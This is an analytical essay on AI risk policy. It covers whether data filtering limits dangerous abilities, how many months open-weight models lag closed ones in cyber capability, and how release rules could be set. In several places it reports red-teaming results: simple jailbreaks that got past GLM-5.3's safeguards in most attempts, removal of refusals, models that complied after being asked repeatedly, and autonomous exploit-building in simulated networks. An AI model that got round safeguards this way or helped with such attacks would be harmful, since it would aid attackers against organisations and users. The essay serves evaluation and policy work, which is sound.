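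In the gpt-oss test, extra training on security puzzles hardly helped the model, and web access rarely did, because the model lacked general skills such as planning and tool use. If better planning and tool use turn a programming assistant into a capable attacker, an open model may gain that ability from training that contains nothing about attacks.

A hacker can also recover missing knowledge more easily than a biologist can. The model can read a program's source code or documentation during the attack, and it gets feedback within seconds on whether an attempt worked. The biology models had the same weakness to supplied text. Filtering may still slow down people who rely on known tricks, but I don't expect it to keep a strong programming model from becoming useful to attackers. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate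 them.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the others had fewer than 2 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest filtered model in these experiments.

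Filtering works better as models grow, within the range of sizes that researchers have tested. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and Anthropic found it for its removable groups up to 5 billion parameters. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in specialised models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made these models worse at tasks about viruses, with a greater effect in larger models, but no worse at tasks about other proteins. Developers usually release such models with open weights, so filtering has a practical use here.

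However, "works better" here means that the gap between the filtered and the unfiltered model grows. Both models improve, but the filtered one improves more slowly, so a very large filtered model could still know more about a dangerous subject than a small unfiltered one. It may also work out missing facts from related fields, or learn from the few documents that the filter missed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but notes that researchers have not established which training content leads to which abilities.

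The gpt-oss study includes a comparison of larger models. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology collections in gpt-oss's training data, so it expected o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full collections, to do better at biology. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well. This doesn't contradict the smaller experiments, because halving the data is much milder than removing it and the models differed in other ways. But it suggests that a developer who wants a large model to lack knowledge of a subject has to remove nearly all the training data on it.

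## Comparisons of open and closed models: how long restrictions keep a capability scarce

Once people can download an open-weight model as capable as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters no longer keep those capabilities from anyone determined to have them. In recent cybersecurity tests, the best open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The tests did not cover biology, where defenders probably need more time to prepare.

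Suppose that in January a company builds a model that can find a new kind of software flaw, and lets only selected partners use it. If another developer publishes a model with the same ability in September, the restriction has kept the ability scarce for eight months.

That is the most the restriction can buy. If the company sells a filtered version to the public in May, an attacker who can jailbreak it has to wait only until May. If the partners don't get the model until March, they have six months' head start instead of eight. (All these dates are invented.)

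In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to chosen defenders. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. If the two models are as similar as that suggests, the restriction kept the capability scarce for a little under five months.

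### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give open and closed models the same tests, then look for the first closed model that scored as well as the open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release is the better measure of how long an ability stayed scarce, because the later figure measures how dated the best open model had become by December.

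Britain's AISI concentrates on cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to problems for experts. The models also attacked simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used new networks with stronger defences.

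In the US, CAISI (2026) combines many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 1 in 2 to 10 in 11. The research group Epoch AI has an index of general ability and a separate cyber index. Lee and Barry (2026) used the cyber index to rate GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

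| Source and date | Open model | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
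| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 months at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | Nearly 6 months at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8–10 months on those with private questions, but only 4–6 months on those with public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into the training data, so the private tests probably measure the lag more accurately.

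The estimated lag also depends on the date it is counted from. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". That places those closed models between late March and late April, around the time of Mythos Preview. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights instead would make the lag almost two months shorter, close to the five months in Anthropic's case.

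How far open models lag in general ability doesn't reliably indicate how far they lag in cybersecurity. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, while Epoch AI's two estimates suggest the opposite. AISI measured a cybersecurity lag of 6–10 months for most of 2025. That lag has since shrunk, but AISI's latest results suggest it has held roughly steady since July.

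### A short lag can hide a large gap in ability

The same lag in months can mean a small or a large gap in capability, because closed models improve unevenly. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, both in April 2026. An open model that matched February's best closed model was therefore only a few months behind in June, but far less capable at cyber tasks.

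In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, released in July, on a 32-step attack against a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment also tested it on 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so on about 20 of them.

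The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Distillation trains a model on a rival model's answers, so it can copy only what the rival model will answer. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also lengthen the lag by keeping dangerous answers out of other developers' training data.

But the effect did not last long. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out less than four months after Kimi K3's release, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. In October the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

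These simulations are better evidence about weakly defended organisations than about banks. The network that Kimi K3 attacked had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure it could be breached.

The evidence for biology is much thinner. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did, but this test measured whether the model would answer, not how good its answers were. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on some biology tests roughly four months after o3 came out, but that is one comparison of models that are now old.

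### What open-weight developers do before release

Although Z.ai gives its models away, it said it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions at first to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports.

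*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest cyber models. Two weeks may be enough for security partners to find and fix some of the worst flaws in their own products, but it is not enough for most of their customers to install the fixes. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot chose a custom licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

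Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, benefits from this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM. But government tests of similar models also found weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times.

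Chinese open models show signs of progress in resisting jailbreaks. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. This helps a business that puts the model behind a public chatbot, where visitors can only type prompts, but it does not help against people who run the model themselves.

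Among American developers, Amazon and Meta have frameworks with capability thresholds, and OpenAI ran its worst-case test on gpt-oss before release.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the restricted model to find software flaws before attackers do. Anthropic says partners who used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But a flaw can still be exploited until someone writes a fix and users install it.

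Suppose, in the example with invented dates, that a software company gets the model in February and needs three months to search its products and another month for each fix. The last fixes are ready in June. A customer who installs them within two months is safe by August, just before the downloadable model arrives. A hospital that updates its machines once a year may still be exposed the following spring.

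Publishing a security fix can help attackers, and anyone can read Firefox's fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to attack Firefox. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, which cost roughly $1,000 each. The attack worked if a user simply visited a malicious website.

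An attacker would still need to get people to visit the site, but the cost is low enough for an ordinary criminal. Software makers can respond by shipping updates sooner after they publish a fix, and months of warning help them make that change. AISI also points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encouraging organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. A hospital, for example, can start on basic security without access to a restricted model.

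Preparing against disease is slower. In eight months, a government could buy masks, expand its testing of wastewater for unusual germs, and require companies that make DNA to check their orders more carefully. It could not develop a vaccine against an unknown threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, even though developers knew which virus to target.

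A biological attack also takes longer to prepare, because the laboratory work may take months or years, whereas a hacker could use a model on the day they download it.

Delay has some value even if defenders do nothing with it. Suppose an unguarded model would add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic epidemic every month, an invented figure since nobody knows the real one. Keeping the capability scarce for eight months would then avoid a risk of about 0.8%. The possible harm in biology is so large that a short delay may be valuable even if it allows little preparation.

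### Do restrictions only burden honest users?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe complains that the US denied defenders the best closed model just as attackers got a nearly equivalent open one. Before GLM-5.2, an attacker who wanted a capable AI agent faced serious obstacles. Saxe expects criminals to start selling private access to open models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

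Defenders can download open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web. If a company refuses an honest user access to its closed model, the user therefore loses only that model's remaining lead over open ones. That lead can be substantial, as the gap between Kimi K3 and the best US models showed. A small firm may also lack the servers and staff to run a large open model itself.

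The opposing view is that delay and inconvenience stop most attackers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop, so an amateur has to rent servers or trust a stranger's service. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so even that obstacle may be temporary.

Open models are cheaper to use, however. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the least capable of these models, but an attacker may accept that because about 70 attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

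No one knows how many would-be attackers give up when a hosted model refuses. The operator of the banned virology service switched models, but a bored teenager might not. Restrictions probably work best against people with little skill or patience and worst against organised groups.

The evidence since GLM-5.3's release is inconclusive. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level and that little had visibly changed. He argued that an open release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

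A wave of disclosures, which some people called Black October, then revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the original argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Neither the quiet weeks nor the wave of disclosures is strong evidence, because victims often discover break-ins late and more disclosures may mean that defenders are using the time to find flaws, as they were supposed to.

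### The argument from marginal risk

Supporters of open release often ask about a new model's *marginal risk*, which is the danger it adds beyond the danger from models people can already download. If a criminal can use Kimi K3.1 Pro today, they have little reason to switch to a weaker model.

Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used. Ergo scored 323. Judged by general ability, Ergo adds little for attackers, but it gives companies an American alternative they can run privately. Amazon would still have to test Ergo on specific dangerous tasks, since a model with a lower average score can be better at one of them.

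Anthropic's rules on searching for software flaws rest partly on the same argument. Its weakness is that the baseline keeps moving, as it does with the jailbreak severity scale. If each new open model gives attackers 5% more help than the last, after ten releases they have 63% more help than at the start (1.05 to the power of 10 is about 1.63). The argument is therefore strongest for a model like Ergo, which was released after a better one. It does not excuse the developer that releases a dangerous ability first, because that release raises the baseline for everyone else.

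Being first also matters because nobody can recall an open model. The same permanence can benefit users. AISI notes that providers cannot change or withdraw a model that users run themselves, a protection businesses lacked when they lost Fable 5 overnight in June. Open weights also serve privacy and research, including some of AISI's own safety work.

In an article in The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defence most, because a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated in the same article, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument fits a company like Hugging Face, whose engineers can set up a new defence during an attack, but most hospitals have to wait for a supplier to do it.

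### Rules for open weights

Governments could ask developers to let officials test a model before release, as the White House does for some closed models under a voluntary framework. The Next Web reports that the framework has so far left out open models. That seems backwards, since testing before release is more valuable when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The omission may reflect the limits of US influence, because the leading open models come from China.

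For the same reason, an American ban on open weights would achieve little at present. Raschka found that the best US open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. A ban would have prevented Ergo's release, but attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban would matter more if an American company were about to publish the strongest open model.

An agreement to delay the most dangerous releases would need to include most of the Chinese developers that openly release powerful models. *Red Lines (2026)*, a US report that treats Chinese AI as a growing threat to national security, counts at least seven of them. Z.ai's two-week pause suggests that at least one of these companies accepts that some delay can be justified, but it doesn't show how long a delay the company would accept.

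Any such rule would depend on someone measuring when an open model crosses a dangerous level, and CAISI is one of the few public bodies that do this. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify two actions reported in the press, the White House's removal of two of CAISI's leaders and a block on CAISI publishing assessments of models (Khanna, 2026). CAISI did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 the following month. If it stopped publishing assessments, Americans would depend more on AISI, on independent groups such as Epoch AI, and on Anthropic's judgement of its own competitors.
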